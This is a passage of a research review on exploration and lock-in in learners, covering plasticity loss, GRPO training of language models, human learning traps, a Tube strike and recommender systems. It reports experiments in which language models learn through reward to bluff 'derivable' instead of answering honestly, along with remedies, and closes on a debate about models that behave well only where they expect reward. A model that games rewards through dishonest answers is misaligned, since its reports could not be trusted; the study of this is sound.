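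Image classification provides the clearest evidence that rarely trying the alternative is not the only cause of this resistance. *Maintaining Plasticity in Deep Continual Learning* (2023) trained networks on thousands of successive tasks built from ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs. The networks received the correct label for every training image and chose no actions, so they could not neglect an option, yet their ability to learn new tasks still declined severely. *Loss of Plasticity in Continual Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2023) found that when the environment kept changing, only a tiny fraction of a game-playing network's units still produced any output, which left little for an update to adjust.

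On-policy learners can also lose plasticity, even though they have no large buffer of old data to overfit. In *A Study of Plasticity Loss in On-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Juliani and Ash (2024) found this loss throughout their experiments whenever the environment shifted. Several remedies that work in other settings failed, and some did worse than no remedy.

Researchers still don't agree on why neural networks lose plasticity, the ability to keep learning. *AltNet* (2025) describes the cause as unknown. *The Rank and Gradient Lost in Non-stationarity* (2026) claims to identify two causes and focuses on one, a weakening of the gradients that drive learning. *Bridging Exploration and Loss of Plasticity in On-Policy Reinforcement Learning* (Grieco, D'Elia and colleagues, 2026) describes almost the opposite for one common type of learner, in which the gradients become too large as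 exploration narrows.

Grieco and colleagues studied PPO with continuous actions, such as the forces on a robot's joints. The network outputs a preferred action, and the learner draws its actual action from a bell curve centered on it. The curve's width, σ, usually shrinks during training. They prove that, under mild assumptions, the size of the gradients grows at least in proportion to 1/σ and the curvature of the training objective at least in proportion to 1/σ². Halving the width roughly quadruples the curvature, so a step size that was safe before can become destructive.

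Their main test was a simulated four-legged robot on ground whose slipperiness changed every two million steps. Standard PPO eventually collapsed, but adding a penalty on large network weights prevented this. When the researchers ran standard PPO without the penalty but made σ follow the path it had taken in a penalized run, it did about as well as that run, with rewards around 4,000. When they instead left σ narrow and reduced the learning rate in proportion to σ², the collapse disappeared but rewards stagnated slightly above 2,000. Smaller steps can compensate for sharper curvature, but they don't make the robot try more varied movements, so undersampling may well explain the remaining shortfall.

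Widening exploration also helped a robot arm adapt after the researchers locked one of its joints. With σ reset to its starting value, the arm solved the altered task in simulation within 100 training iterations. On a real arm, the reset policy scored significantly better over 50 target positions, although that comparison used only one trained policy per method.

Grieco and colleagues conclude that σ, the policy's exploration width, can alone explain why many existing remedies work. That may hold for PPO with Gaussian policies, but it can't be the general explanation, because the ImageNet networks had no exploration width to lose.

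Loss of plasticity is another cause, alongside undersampling, misestimation and inexperience. The learner has enough evidence for the better option, but its network can no longer learn from it. Undersampling is worst for options that are rarely tried and only slightly better, whereas a network that has lost plasticity also resists large, well-documented improvements. Training a fresh network on the same data, as Nikishin and colleagues did, can separate the two causes. If the fresh network adopts the better option, the problem was in the old network. If it doesn't, there may be too little data.

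In the running example, the buffer would probably hold too little data for a reset to help directly. Its 1,000 rounds include only about ten trials of the challenger, far short of the 370 needed for a reliable comparison, and resetting the network adds none. A reset can help indirectly if the new network chooses more evenly for a while and so tries the challenger more often. An on-policy learner has no stored experience from which to relearn what it already knew, so it would have to relearn it from new, poorly rewarded trials during that period.

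## Experiments with language models trained by reinforcement learning

A language model writes its answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Its options are whole answers, and there are too many for each to have its own logit. Researchers therefore usually group answers by strategy, for example by which of two methods they use to solve an equation. The most common training method in these experiments, GRPO (group relative policy optimization), is close enough to softmax policy gradient that the results can be compared directly with the bandit results.

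### How GRPO scores a group of answers

For each prompt, the model samples a group of answers, often eight, and a program gives each one a reward. An answer's advantage is its reward minus the group's average. Standard GRPO then divides the advantage by the standard deviation of the group's rewards, though some versions leave this out. Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. If all the answers in a group earn the same reward, every advantage is zero and the group produces no update.

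If a model uses a strategy in a fraction x of its answers, the probability that a group of n answers contains it at least once is 1 − (1 − x)ⁿ. For a group of eight, this is 7.7% when x is 1% and 0.8% when x is 0.1%. Groups without the strategy give it no direct update, but its probability can still change because updates to the sampled answers alter parameters that all answers share.

Even a group that includes the challenger provides little evidence about a small gap. Suppose one answer uses the challenger and seven use the incumbent, with the success rates of the running example. The challenger's advantage averages +0.175 if it succeeds and −0.7 if it fails, so one failure cancels four successes. Because the challenger succeeds 85% of the time, its advantage still averages +0.044 overall, but a model needs many such groups before that average outweighs the noise.

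For two options, Bottman and Oblomkov derive the average total push that a group gives one over the other, without division by the standard deviation, as (n − 1)x(1 − x)Δ. For groups of eight, the push per answer is 7/8 of the ordinary softmax gradient, so a learner with separate logits would take about as long to switch to the better option under GRPO as under the exact equations. Larger groups barely help. A strategy used in 1% of answers appears in 47% of groups of 64, but a group that size takes eight times as many answers to produce as a group of eight.

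### When both strategies are already common

Krishnamurthy, Huang and Rajaraman (2026), in *Select and Improve*, tested the favourable case, in which the model already uses each strategy often. They invented an arithmetic with 11 relabelled numbers so that a small model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, could not rely on methods it already knew. Some problems gave a starting number and asked for the result of a series of steps, while others gave the result and asked for the starting number. They used worked examples of two to five steps to teach the model to reason forward through the steps, backward from the result, or either way at random. They then trained it by reinforcement learning on problems with six to nine steps.

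| Strategies in the worked examples | Accuracy on 6–9 steps before reinforcement learning | Accuracy afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Backward only | 24.5% | 50.8% |
| Forward only | 57.0% | 58.3% |
| Both, chosen at random | 47.0% | 95.7% |

Within about 40 training steps, the model that knew both strategies had learned to reason forward when the problem gave the starting number and backward when it gave the result. Bandit theory predicts such a quick switch. When the model uses each strategy half the time, 99% of groups of eight contain both. The gap in accuracy was also large. Before reinforcement learning, the forward-only model solved 97% of the forward problems and the backward-only model solved 12%. With this gap and equal use of both strategies, the average push is about 430 times as strong as in the running example.

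The language model applied what it had learned to problems it had not trained on, whereas in the simplest bandit model every new problem would need its own trials. It also did not settle on one strategy for everything. When 90% of the training problems favoured forward reasoning, it used forward reasoning about 90% of the time and got nearly everything right.

Models trained on only one strategy before reinforcement learning never learned the other during it. The forward-only model's accuracy on problems that suit backward reasoning was 10.7% before reinforcement learning and 11.0% after it. Krishnamurthy and colleagues therefore recommend including several strategies in the training data beforehand, which in their experiment led to a result of 96% rather than 58%. Similarly, on problems that chain several parts together, models trained on two-part examples learned to solve three to five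 parts, while models trained only on the separate parts made no progress. They acknowledge that another group did teach such combinations with reinforcement learning.

Raising the learning rate fivefold removed the benefit of having both strategies in three of four configurations, where the model's final score was 51–54%, compared with 96–98% at the normal rate. Those scores are close to those of a model with a single strategy, which would be expected if the fast updates had committed the model to one strategy too early. The higher rate may also have made training unstable in general, because the backward-only model's score fell from 53% to 14% in one of the same configurations.

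### Correct answers that become rarer

Training can raise a model's average accuracy while the model loses some of the correct answers it could once produce. Plyusov, Gorbatovski and colleagues (2026) measured this in *F-GRPO* with pass@k, the share of problems a model solves at least once in k attempts. Before reinforcement learning, Qwen2.5-7B solved 10.9% of problems across six mathematics benchmarks on a single attempt and 70.5% within 256 attempts. After GRPO with groups of eight, it solved 37.3% on a single attempt but only 64.1% within 256.

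An update can do this if its group contains right and wrong answers but no example of a rare correct method. The update then raises the common correct answers, which take probability from the rare ones. If the model answers a prompt correctly with probability μ and uses the rare correct method with probability τ, the chance of such a group is

(1 − τ)ⁿ − (μ − τ)ⁿ − (1 − μ)ⁿ.

The first term is the chance that the group misses the rare method. The other two terms exclude groups whose answers are all right or all wrong, because those groups cause no update. The second column below applies the formula to a prompt with μ = 80% and τ = 1%, and the last two columns show what Plyusov and colleagues measured on Qwen2.5-7B.

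| Group size | Updates the policy but misses the rare method (calculated) | Solved in 1 attempt | Solved in 256 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 32% | 36.2% | 75.0% |
| 4 | 57% | 36.4% | 71.1% |
| 8 | 77% | 37.3% | 64.1% |
| 16 | 83% | 38.4% | 67.5% |
| 32 | 72% | 39.2% | 70.1% |

Very small groups often cause no update, and large ones usually include the rare method, so the damage is greatest at intermediate sizes. The calculated and measured columns reach their worst values at slightly different group sizes, but real prompts vary in μ and τ, and both change during training. The researchers claim only that the general pattern agrees.

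Unlike the challenger, these rare answers earn the same reward as the common correct answers, so the average update does not push a rare answer's probability back up after it falls. Pass@k also fell during training on a maze task where each maze had only one accepted route, so competition between correct answers is not the whole explanation. This result suggests that updates on some mazes made the model less likely to solve others.

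Plyusov and colleagues propose multiplying every advantage in a group by (1 − s)^γ, where s is the share of correct answers in the group and γ is usually 0.5. At that value, a group with one correct answer out of eight keeps 94% of its update, and a group with seven correct answers keeps 35%. On Qwen2.5-7B with groups of eight, the method raised the share of problems solved within 256 attempts from 64.1% to 70.3%, and the share solved in one attempt from 37.3% to 38.6%. Across three models and three training algorithms, the gain at 256 attempts averaged 3.9 percentage points.

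Much of the gain in mathematics may come from smaller updates. When the researchers lowered the learning rate to match the average reduction, the model reached 69.2% within 256 attempts, which gave five of the six points without treating difficult prompts differently. On benchmarks outside mathematics, the lower rate produced only two points of a seven-point gain. A rival method, differential smoothing, did better at 256 attempts (73.8% in mathematics) but slightly worse at one (37.7%).

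The weighting protects correct answers on hard prompts, where successes are few. It would not help the challenger in the running example, because the model already answers that prompt well. Most groups there contain many successes, so with γ = 0.5 the average push towards the challenger would fall by about half.

### When accuracy collapses late in training

A model that loses strategies during training could eventually lose accuracy too. In *All Work and No Play Makes Jack a Dull Boy*, Huang, Xu and Li (2026) trained Qwen and Phi models with GRPO and several variants, and saw accuracy rise, then drop abruptly. Penalties that keep a model close to its original version did not reliably prevent the drop.

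They count two answers as the same strategy if an update that makes one more likely also makes the other more likely, and if updates on the remaining answers affect both in similar ways. They then prove two results under assumptions about learning rate and answer length. First, as long as the model keeps getting some questions right and some wrong, training concentrates nearly all the probability for each question on one strategy. Second, a model can answer many questions correctly only if it keeps a minimum number of usable strategies. They argue that training eventually leaves the model with fewer than this minimum, and that accuracy then collapses.

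Bandit theory predicts that a learner will concentrate on one strategy, but not that its accuracy will collapse. With separate logits, exact gradients and small enough steps, average reward never falls, so a learner does not become less accurate by giving up every strategy but one. The cause of the collapse must therefore involve something the theory leaves out, such as shared parameters, large steps or sampling noise. In an arithmetic experiment by Krishnamurthy and colleagues, a model also concentrated on one strategy for each type of problem and remained about 96% accurate. This isn't a counterexample to Huang and colleagues' theorem, however, because they assume that different questions rarely share an answer, and the arithmetic problems have only 11 possible answers. They exempt GPQA, a science test with four choices per question, for the same reason.

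In their remedy, Mesh Learning, another language model first writes four short descriptions of possible strategies for each question, and the model being trained samples answers from each. A penalty also compares how much more likely each strategy's correct answers have become since training began, holding back the strategies that have gained most and strengthening those that have gained less. On the 2026 AIME, a mathematics competition, Qwen3-4B scored 56.7% with Mesh Learning and 43.3% with the best of the other methods, a difference of about four of the 30 problems. Gains elsewhere were smaller but more consistent. With Qwen2.5-7B, Mesh Learning beat the strongest alternative on each of four benchmarks by 1.6 to 3.4 points.

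Without the penalty, adding the strategy descriptions to GRPO left its score unchanged at 43.3%. Since the descriptions guarantee that the model tries every strategy, undersampling can't be the only problem. The model may fail to retain a strategy even after sampling it regularly.

Huang and colleagues also propose an early-warning index that measures how much the updates from different answers in a group point in the same direction. The index is 1 when the answers are unrelated, and they set the alarm at 1.013. In their example GRPO run, the index passed that level early, well before accuracy fell.

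### An honest answer that improves with practice

In Bottman and Oblomkov's experiments, a strategy's success rate depends on how often the model uses it. In their main task, a Qwen2.5-3B model receives a set of facts and rules and must decide whether a goal follows from them. If it does not, answering "derivable" is a bluff that always earns a reward of b = 0.6. The honest answer, "underivable", must include a list of everything that does follow. It earns r if a checking program accepts the list, which happens with probability p, so its average reward is pr. In any group that contains both answers, the average update shifts the model towards honesty when pr/b is above 1 and towards bluffing when it is below 1.

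This comparison predicted most outcomes without any fitted constants. Across seven combinations of model and task, including finding bugs in code and admitting ignorance on school mathematics, no run that started with pr/b above 1 collapsed (ended at most 20% honest). The rule depends on leaving out GRPO's usual division by the standard deviation. The researchers calculate that including it would lower the threshold for the main model to r = b, or pr/b = 0.77.

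#### The early dip

At the start of training, the main model gave the honest answer on 99% of the relevant problems. It rarely bluffed, although at pr/b = 0.95 bluffing earned about 0.03 more than honesty. In a bandit with separate logits, an option this rare, with this small an advantage, would spread slowly. Yet by step 40, the share of honest answers had fallen to between 47% and 61% in the four runs with a checker.

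The fall was so quick because of generalisation. The training set also contained problems whose goal did follow from the facts, and on those "derivable" was the right answer. Each update on them made the model more likely to begin with "derivable" on every problem, including the ones where it was a bluff. Bottman and Oblomkov show that, to a first approximation, a training step increases honesty only if

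p̃r/b > 1 + κ.

Here p̃ is the success rate on problems where the model still gives both answers, and κ is the relative strength of the push from the other problems. For the untrained model, κ was about 2.7, while the bluff's payoff advantage contributed only about 0.05. Nearly all the early pressure to bluff therefore came from problems the model was learning to answer correctly.

κ shrinks once the model answers those other problems consistently, so runs that start only a little above the threshold dip before they recover. At pr/b = 1.07 and 1.25, honesty fell from 99% to between 84% and 94% and then returned to between 94% and 98%. The dip was much deeper on code, where the model had to say whether a function was correct or give an input that made it fail. At 1.25, a 3B coding model went from recognising most faulty programs to recognising none, and had climbed back to 39% when training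 stopped at step 100. These percentages count only the model's most probable answer, so 0% does not mean that it had stopped producing honest answers altogether.

To test the explanation, the researchers removed the correct programs from the training set. The coding model then recognised 92% of faulty programs at step 10, compared with 26% when the correct programs were present. But with no correct programs to discourage it, the model was calling every program faulty by step 30. A very high reward for finding bugs had a similar but milder effect. At pr/b = 3, two coding models accepted only 45% and 52% of correct programs after training, down from 80% and 74% before.

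#### The race

Below the threshold, honest answers become rarer, but under the checker they also improve. In the four checked runs at pr/b = 0.95, honesty fell to a low of between 6% and 48%, while the success rate of honest attempts rose from 0.77 to about 0.87. This raised pr/b to 1.06 or more, so honesty began to earn more reward than bluffing, and it recovered in all four runs. Nearly all of the rise was real improvement; the researchers estimate that only about one of the 12 points arose because the model had dropped the problems it found hardest. The lottery did not reward better work, so the success rate stayed near its original level while honest attempts were common, and honesty never recovered.

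Practice had less time to help when the starting payoff was lower. At a starting payoff of 0.93, the two runs checked looked alike for the first 30 steps, but after 100 steps one was 76% honest and the other 35%. At 0.80, all three runs collapsed.

The runs at 0.92 used harder problems, on which the model's success rate was 0.66 and had to pass 0.72 before honest answers received more reward. It passed 0.72 between steps 20 and 40, but over the same steps the share of honest answers fell from 37–51% to 4–15%. Honest answers were now the better option but also rare, so they recovered slowly, for the reason bandit theory gives. An option that improves with practice can win only if it becomes the better one before the policy has all but stopped choosing it, and it wins soon only if the policy still chooses it fairly often at that point.

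Bottman and Oblomkov built a mathematical model of this race and recorded its predictions for the 0.92 runs before they finished. The model predicted that each checked run had a 4–13% chance of winning within 160 steps, and none of the three won. If that prediction was right, there was a 66–88% chance that all three would lose, so this outcome alone is a weak test. The model also predicted that the checked runs would stay more honest than the lottery runs, and all of the checked runs did from step 60 on.

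Training changed the collapsed models' answers much more than their internal representations, which still distinguished the two kinds of problem. Before training, the researchers fitted a simple classifier to the main model's activations. After the collapse, this classifier still ranked a derivable problem above an underivable one in 92–99% of random pairs.

#### Generous first, then strict

A trainer can give a model time to practice by rewarding the honest answer more at first. Bottman and Oblomkov trained the main model with the checker for 100 steps at pr/b = 3, then cut the reward to a level that would have given the untrained model a ratio of 0.95. By then the success rate had risen to 0.87, so the actual ratio was 1.06. Honesty stayed between 89% and 99% for the next 100 steps, without the deep fall seen in the earlier runs. When a lottery replaced the checker during the high-reward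 phase, the success rate did not improve, and honesty fell to 29% after the cut before recovering to 83%.

On the harder problems, the generous phase lasted 200 steps and rewarded only answers with valid supporting work. The researchers then trained three runs at the payoff that had been 0.92 for the untrained model. All three stayed at least 67% honest and ended between 78% and 82%, compared with 20–47% without the generous phase. Extra training could explain part of the difference, since these models had 360 steps in total and the others had 160. The three runs also started from the same model from the generous phase.

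The researchers recommend cutting the payoff only once the model's current success rate is high enough to keep pr/b above 1. Unlike an entropy bonus, this schedule does not require the model to keep trying options that do badly. But the trainer must know in advance which answer is worth practicing and be able to check it.

### When the reward counts votes

Majority-vote training uses no answer key or checker. The model samples a group of answers to a question, and every answer that agrees with the most common one earns a reward of 1. If five of eight answers are B and three are D, the B answers earn 1 and the D answers earn 0, regardless of which is correct.

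Such a reward depends on how common an answer is, unlike the rewards in a bandit with fixed payoffs. Suppose a model gives the correct answer 1% of the time and the same wrong answer the other 99%. When the correct answer appears once in a group of eight, it gets a reward of 0 and the other seven get 1, so trying it makes it rarer. It can win the vote only if it appears at least four times, which happens in less than one group in a million. More training therefore strengthens whichever answer is already most common, whereas with fixed payoffs it eventually helps a better option.

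Hwang, Park and colleagues (2026), in *The Race Is Decided Early!*, calculated the chance that the answer in second place at the start overtakes the leader. For small steps and a separate logit for each answer, it is approximately

1 − Φ(ζ₀ / (σ√η)),

where ζ₀ is the initial difference between the two logits, η is the step size, σ measures the accumulated noise of the votes, and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. In a simulated question with ten possible answers, groups of eight and a step size of 0.02, the runner-up won 30% of the time, as the formula predicts.

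An upset of that kind requires a near tie. With only two possible answers and the same settings, the formula gives the runner-up a 30% chance if the starting shares are about 50.9% and 49.1%. If they are 55% and 45%, its chance is about 0.2%. Smaller steps reduce the noise further and make the initial leader even more certain to win, even if it is wrong. Under the linear reward-inaction rule, by contrast, smaller steps help the better option.

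The winning answer is usually settled long before the model becomes confident. In the two-answer version, starting from an exact tie, about 90% of the noise that decides the winner arrives in the first 140 steps, while the winner typically needs around a thousand steps to reach a 95% share. Early noise matters most because any lead it creates then grows by itself. Hwang and colleagues call a question locked in once an answer reaches 95%. Among 1,792 locked-in questions in sets trained for 300 steps, no leading answer later lost its lead. This is closer to true lock-in than to delay, since by then even the average update favours the leader.

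The formula with separate logits failed badly on real language models. Hwang and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-1.5B, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.2-1B on multiple-choice questions with ten options, usually one question at a time. To match the outcomes, the formula needed a step size 12 to 40 times as large as the real one. The error came from the other eight answers. As they lose votes, their logits fall, and the shared parameters also lower the logits of the two leading answers. The leading answer that shares more with the losing answers falls further, so the runner-up can win.

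The researchers measured these connections before training and included them in the forecast. They scored the forecasts by average squared error; always predicting 50% scores 0.25. In cases where no third answer was likely to interfere, the separate-logit formula scored 0.243 for Qwen2.5-1.5B and the corrected formula scored 0.146. The corrected formula uses no constants fitted to the outcomes, but it assumes one-token answers and a simplified version of GRPO, and it hasn't been shown to work for long reasoning.

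Training on several questions at once adds another source of interference, because a question that settles early keeps pushing the others towards the letter that won it. When 64 questions shared the same updates, the initial leader won on 68% of them, compared with 83% when the model trained on each question separately. With this reward, an upset can be good or bad. For Qwen2.5-1.5B, the leader was wrong and the runner-up right on 113 of the 500 questions. Hwang and colleagues suggest using the forecasts to find questions whose outcome is still open, where a few correct labels or some extra exploration would have the most influence.

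## Evidence from people and from deployed recommender systems

People also learn from the results of their own choices, and they get no results from options they avoid. In a laboratory, researchers set the value of every option, so they can tell when someone is wrongly avoiding a good one. Records from commuters and video platforms cover far more choices, but nobody knows the options' true values.

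### Learning traps in the laboratory

*The Hot Stove Effect* (Denrell, 2023) reviews studies in which the effect could explain people's risk aversion and mistrust. *The Attentional Learning Trap and How to Avoid It* (Rich and Gureckis, 2015) reports that the simplest version, in which a person wrongly gives up on a single unpredictable option, is surprisingly hard to produce in experiments. Rich and Gureckis produced a similar error without bad luck.

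The 101 online participants played beekeepers who visited 64 hives, one after another, and chose whether to harvest each. The bees varied in four binary features, such as stripes or spots and single or double wings, which made 16 varieties. The four varieties with one combination of two features, such as stripes and double wings, were dangerous, and the other 12 were friendly. Harvesting a friendly hive earned 2 cents, harvesting a dangerous one lost 10, and avoiding a hive earned nothing. Each variety gave the same result every time.

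After a few stings, a participant might decide that all striped bees are dangerous. This rule prevents every sting, but it also excludes four friendly varieties, which reduces earnings from 24 to 16 cents per 16 hives. The participant never harvests from striped bees again, and so never learns that some are friendly.

One group saw results only for the hives they harvested. The other group also learned what each avoided hive would have given. Both groups then took a test without feedback.

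| | Saw results of harvested hives only | Saw results of all hives |
|---|---|---|
| Correct choices in the test | 71.5% | 81.5% |
| Choices that fit a one-feature rule | 83% | 74% |
| Named the right two features | 22.9% | 40.4% |
| Estimated share of dangerous hives (truth: 25%) | 35.8% | 28.2% |

The first two differences are statistically significant, and the last two narrowly miss the usual threshold. The groups did not differ significantly in average earnings, partly because a few fully informed participants harvested nearly everything.

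Rich and Gureckis did not count how many people fell into the trap. The choices of a participant who applied the correct rule perfectly would match a one-feature rule 75% of the time, and those of a fully trapped participant would match it 100% of the time. If everyone in the first group had done one or the other, the group's score of 83% would mean that about a third were trapped. But many of them probably followed neither rule consistently, because the group's accuracy was below the 75% that the one-feature rule achieves.

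These participants explored at first, harvesting more often than the fully informed group over the first 16 hives, as if they valued the information. By the end, however, they harvested fewer of the friendly hives. Simulations with a standard model of category learning suggest why. The model fell into the trap when it received only the results of its own harvests and could learn to ignore features. It escaped when it received the same amount of feedback on randomly chosen hives, so the trap depended on which hives it had results for. Here, as in a neural network with shared parameters, experience with one option changes how the learner treats options it has not tried.

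The only remedy that Rich and Gureckis tested on people was showing them the results of the hives they avoided. In simulations, they also tried giving each variety a distinctive mark and hiding a random feature on some trials. When the simulated learning lasted as long as the experiment, the marks helped only slightly and the hiding did harm, but both helped after five times as much learning. In later experiments, reported in *The limits of learning*, Rich and Gureckis (2018) found that people robustly fell into the trap despite various interventions that should have helped. According to discussion slides from the Becker Friedman Institute (2025), participants in that work who saw only the results of their own choices said they attended to one feature, while those who saw all results said they attended to both.

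In *Children are more exploratory and learn more than adults*, Liquin and Gopnik found that preschoolers and early school-aged children explored more than adults in a task of this kind and learned its true structure better, although exploring in such a task can lead to losses.

### Repeating a choice regardless of its result

People might also stay with an option because they chose it before. This is a separate cause of persistence, since it would affect even someone who knew every option's value.

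To separate it from learning by reward, researchers can fit a model with two running records for each option. The first, Q, is the person's estimate of the option's reward and moves towards each new result. The second, C, is a choice trace, which moves towards 1 when the person chooses the option and towards 0 when they choose something else. The probability of choosing an option is then proportional to

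exp(βQ + κC),

where β is the influence of reward and κ the influence of repetition. The two influences pull in opposite directions after a disappointing result, which lowers Q but raises C. If people tend to leave an option after it fails, the fitted β will be large. If they become more likely to choose it again whether it succeeded or failed, κ will be large. Researchers can check whether the second record is necessary by comparing how well the models with and without it predict choices that they did not use for fitting.

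A tendency to repeat choices is sometimes hard to distinguish from lopsided learning, because someone who learns readily from successes but hardly at all from failures will also keep choosing an option after it fails. Fitting a model without a choice trace can therefore make repetition look like lopsided learning, and fitting one that assumes equal learning from successes and failures can produce the opposite error.

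The beehive experiment avoids this problem because its two groups differed only in the information they received. Participants in both groups could fall into repeating their choices, so repetition alone cannot explain why the less informed group relied more on a single feature.

### The 2014 London Underground strike

On 5 and 6 February 2014, a strike closed 171 of the London Underground's 270 stations for at least part of the time, and many commuters had to find another way to work. Larcom, Rauch and Willems (2015) used the strike as a natural experiment in *The Benefits of Forced Experimentation*. Their data came from Oyster cards, which passengers use to enter and leave the network, and covered 19 January to 15 February. They selected 18,113 people who took the Underground in the morning rush on every working day outside the strike and on at least one strike day. They defined each person's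 usual trip as their most frequent pair of entry and exit stations before the strike.

Some people change their trips in any month, so the researchers measured how much less often disrupted commuters made their usual trip after the strike, and subtracted the same change among the other commuters. They also looked at people who had made the same trip every working day before the strike, and compared how many in each group were making a different one on 14 February. The results depend heavily on who counts as disrupted.

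| Definition of a disrupted commuter | Fall in use of the usual trip, beyond that of other commuters | Extra share of the most regular commuters who switched |
|---|---|---|
| Made a different trip during the strike | 5.7 points | 5.4 points |
| Usual entry or exit station closed | 0.9 points | 2.6 points |
| Trip at least 20% longer or shorter during the strike | 2.1 points | 1.2 points |

Larcom and colleagues prefer the first definition, and *The upside of London Tube strikes* (2015) reports that around one in 20 commuters stuck with their new routes. But that definition depends partly on the commuters' own behaviour. Someone who started a new job that week would have made a different trip both during the strike and afterwards. People with irregular habits were also more likely to count as disrupted, and their "usual" trip was more likely to have been common before the strike by chance.

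Commuters had no control over which stations closed, so the closures are better evidence of cause. But they understate the effect, because a closed interchange could also disrupt someone whose first and last stations stayed open. About 78% of the sample changed their trip during the strike, but only 60% had a usual station that closed, so at least 44% of the rest must have changed too. Correcting for this raises the 0.9 points to about 1.5 or more. If the most regular commuters changed at the same rates, their 2.6 points would become nearly 5. So one in 20 is plausible for people with very regular trips, but much less certain for commuters in general.

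People may have switched because they had found a better route. A habit formed in two days is unlikely to explain it. If a choice trace moves a tenth of the way each day, two days on a new route bring its trace to only 0.19, while the old route's is still 0.81, so repetition alone would have sent people back. Some commuters also alternated between the old and new routes before settling on one, as they might if they were comparing them.

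Two further patterns suggest that people had lacked information. Switching tended to be more common where the Underground map most distorts real distances and among people whose usual line was slow, although the second pattern is statistically weaker. The evidence that the change lasted is limited because the records cover only six working days after the strike.

Travel times also suggest that some of the old routes were poor choices. Disrupted commuters' trips became about 1% shorter relative to those of other commuters, or 20 seconds on an average trip of 32 minutes. If the whole saving came from the one in 20 who switched, they saved an average of nearly seven minutes each. A difference that large is easy to notice after a trial or two, so these commuters had probably never tried the better route. However, some of the time saved may have had nothing to do with switching.

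Larcom and colleagues estimate that saving 40 seconds a day for four years is worth about £380. Commuters who were searching sensibly would have tried another route unless a single day's trial cost them more than that, and the researchers consider such a high cost implausible. Defining disruption by station closures would roughly halve both the time saved and the £380. The argument also assumes that commuters expected a trial to save as much time as the strike did, but someone who had tried a few alternatives without success could reasonably have expected less. The working paper's abstract calls search costs an unlikely explanation, whereas the published version, as Larcom and colleagues summarise it, makes the narrower claim that search costs "alone" are unlikely to explain the behaviour.

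The other 95% may not have had the best routes either. They tried their alternatives on crowded trains while service was reduced, which could make a good route look bad.

### New items in recommender systems

A recommender system scores each available item by how it predicts a user will respond, then shows the items with the highest scores. It bases these predictions largely on responses to what it has already shown. If a new video's predicted score is too low, the system doesn't show it and collects no responses that could raise the score. *Long-Term Value of Exploration* (Su, Wang and colleagues, 2023) describes how this feedback loop leaves much of a platform's content undiscovered.

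An ordinary experiment makes exploration look worse than it is, because users in the test group see more unproven videos and may watch less, while the comparison group also benefits from anything the system learns about those videos. To avoid this, Su and colleagues, who worked at Google and Google DeepMind, divided both the users and the videos of a large short-video platform into groups, so that each group of users saw only its own group of videos. In one group, the system reserved some slots for videos that were new or had few positive responses. A video lost access to these slots once it had received enough positive responses, and the researchers counted only the positive responses it received after that.

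Over three months, the group with reserved slots had 48% more videos that later received over 10,000 positive responses, and 54% more that received over 10 million. The system had evidently been missing future hits as well as minor successes. But an early push can help a video become popular, so these counts don't prove that the videos were better than the ones they displaced.

The researchers ran a separate four-week test of whether a larger stock of discovered videos benefits users. They hid a random part of the catalogue from some users, and the number of satisfied daily users fell, with the loss growing over time. The researchers infer that adding discovered videos would have the opposite effect. This is plausible, but hiding a random selection also removes established favourites, and the benefit of adding videos may level off. In a third test, the system ranked videos by Thompson sampling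 on 0.3% of traffic for six weeks. Positive responses to new videos rose by 1% to 3%, depending on the videos' age, and the number of satisfied daily users also rose.

More recent work shows that dividing the catalogue has its own drawback. In *The Price of Isolation*, Shen, Li and colleagues (2026) report tests at Snap that gave every group the same recommendation policy and varied only the number of available creators. With 10% of viewers in each group, reducing the share of creators from 70% to 10% cut the time viewers spent on new, unfamiliar content by 12.3%. Effects on the whole feed were at most about a tenth as large.

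Their explanation is that viewers respond to the best match available, and a smaller catalogue contains fewer excellent ones. If exceptional matches are rare but far better than the rest, keeping a fraction p of the catalogue reduces engagement by

1 − p^(1/α),

where a smaller α means that exceptional matches stand out more. The size of the catalogue does not appear in the formula. With α = 10, for example, a 5% sample would lose 26% on a platform of any size. Su and colleagues had argued that a test with matching shares of users and videos would give the same result as a full launch. Both of their groups had equally reduced catalogues, so the comparison between them is still fair, but the size of the benefit could be different on the whole platform.

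Other recent tests provide less evidence about exploration itself. *NEXT* (2026) describes a several-week trial on a platform with about 100 million users, in which a new source of suggestions raised watch time by 0.53% and the number of distinct videos users saw by 0.51%. Better predictions could account for some or all of these gains. *Towards Sustainable Growth* (2026) randomised new products in an online shop's search results to track their later performance, and claims a lasting improvement in how well they attracted and converted shoppers.

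### When the reward is not the goal

A 2022 experiment came closer to a forced trial of one kind of content. In *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions*, Luo, Yao and Zhang (2026) studied a campaign on a Chinese video platform with over 400 million daily users. For about a week, the platform raised the scores of short videos in which celebrities told viewers to go to sleep. The boost applied to a random 10% of users between 1 and 5 a.m. and ended for each user after one such video had appeared.

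In a sample of 200,000 people, 18.5% of treated users received a reminder, compared with 2.3% of the others. Treated users' late-night use rose by 14.75% and their total use by 2.18%. Total use was still about 1% higher six weeks later, and late-night use was 3.6% higher after eight weeks.

Luo and colleagues attribute this to forced exploration. They argue that the system had underestimated some users' interest in celebrity content and showed them too little of it to correct the estimate. In their account, the boost produced enough responses to change its recommendations. For eight weeks after the campaign, treated users got about 4% more videos about games and 2.5% more about anime, and the gains were generally largest in categories that celebrity fans already tended to see.

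This account does not easily explain why celebrity entertainment itself gained only 0.6% after the campaign, much less than games. If people watch different things late at night, staying up later would change the mix of videos without the system learning anything new. Users who stayed up during the campaign may also have kept doing so out of habit. The size of the effect calls for caution, because it implies that a single clip of under 30 seconds nearly doubled late-night use among the people the boost led to see it.

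Even if the explanation is right, it is unclear whether the neglected content was better. It was better by the platform's measure, because people watched more, but worse by the campaign's own aim, because they stayed up later. In the bandit models, a challenger that earns more is better by definition. Outside the laboratory, researchers must choose a measure, such as minutes of travel or hours of viewing, and each leaves out things people care about. The Oyster records don't show how crowded a train was or how pleasant the walk from the station was. Commuters take such things into account when they decide to keep a new route, so their decision is some evidence that they are better off. A late-night viewer's decision to keep watching is weaker evidence of that.

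## The dispute over whether reward-seeking would displace learned heuristics

A model trained by reinforcement learning on thousands of tasks learns many heuristics, each useful in only a few of them. It could also learn one general habit: working out what earns reward in the current task and doing that. AI-safety researchers disagree about whether training would eventually replace the established heuristics with this habit if it scored slightly higher. They care because a model that behaves well only where it expects reward for doing so may behave differently elsewhere.

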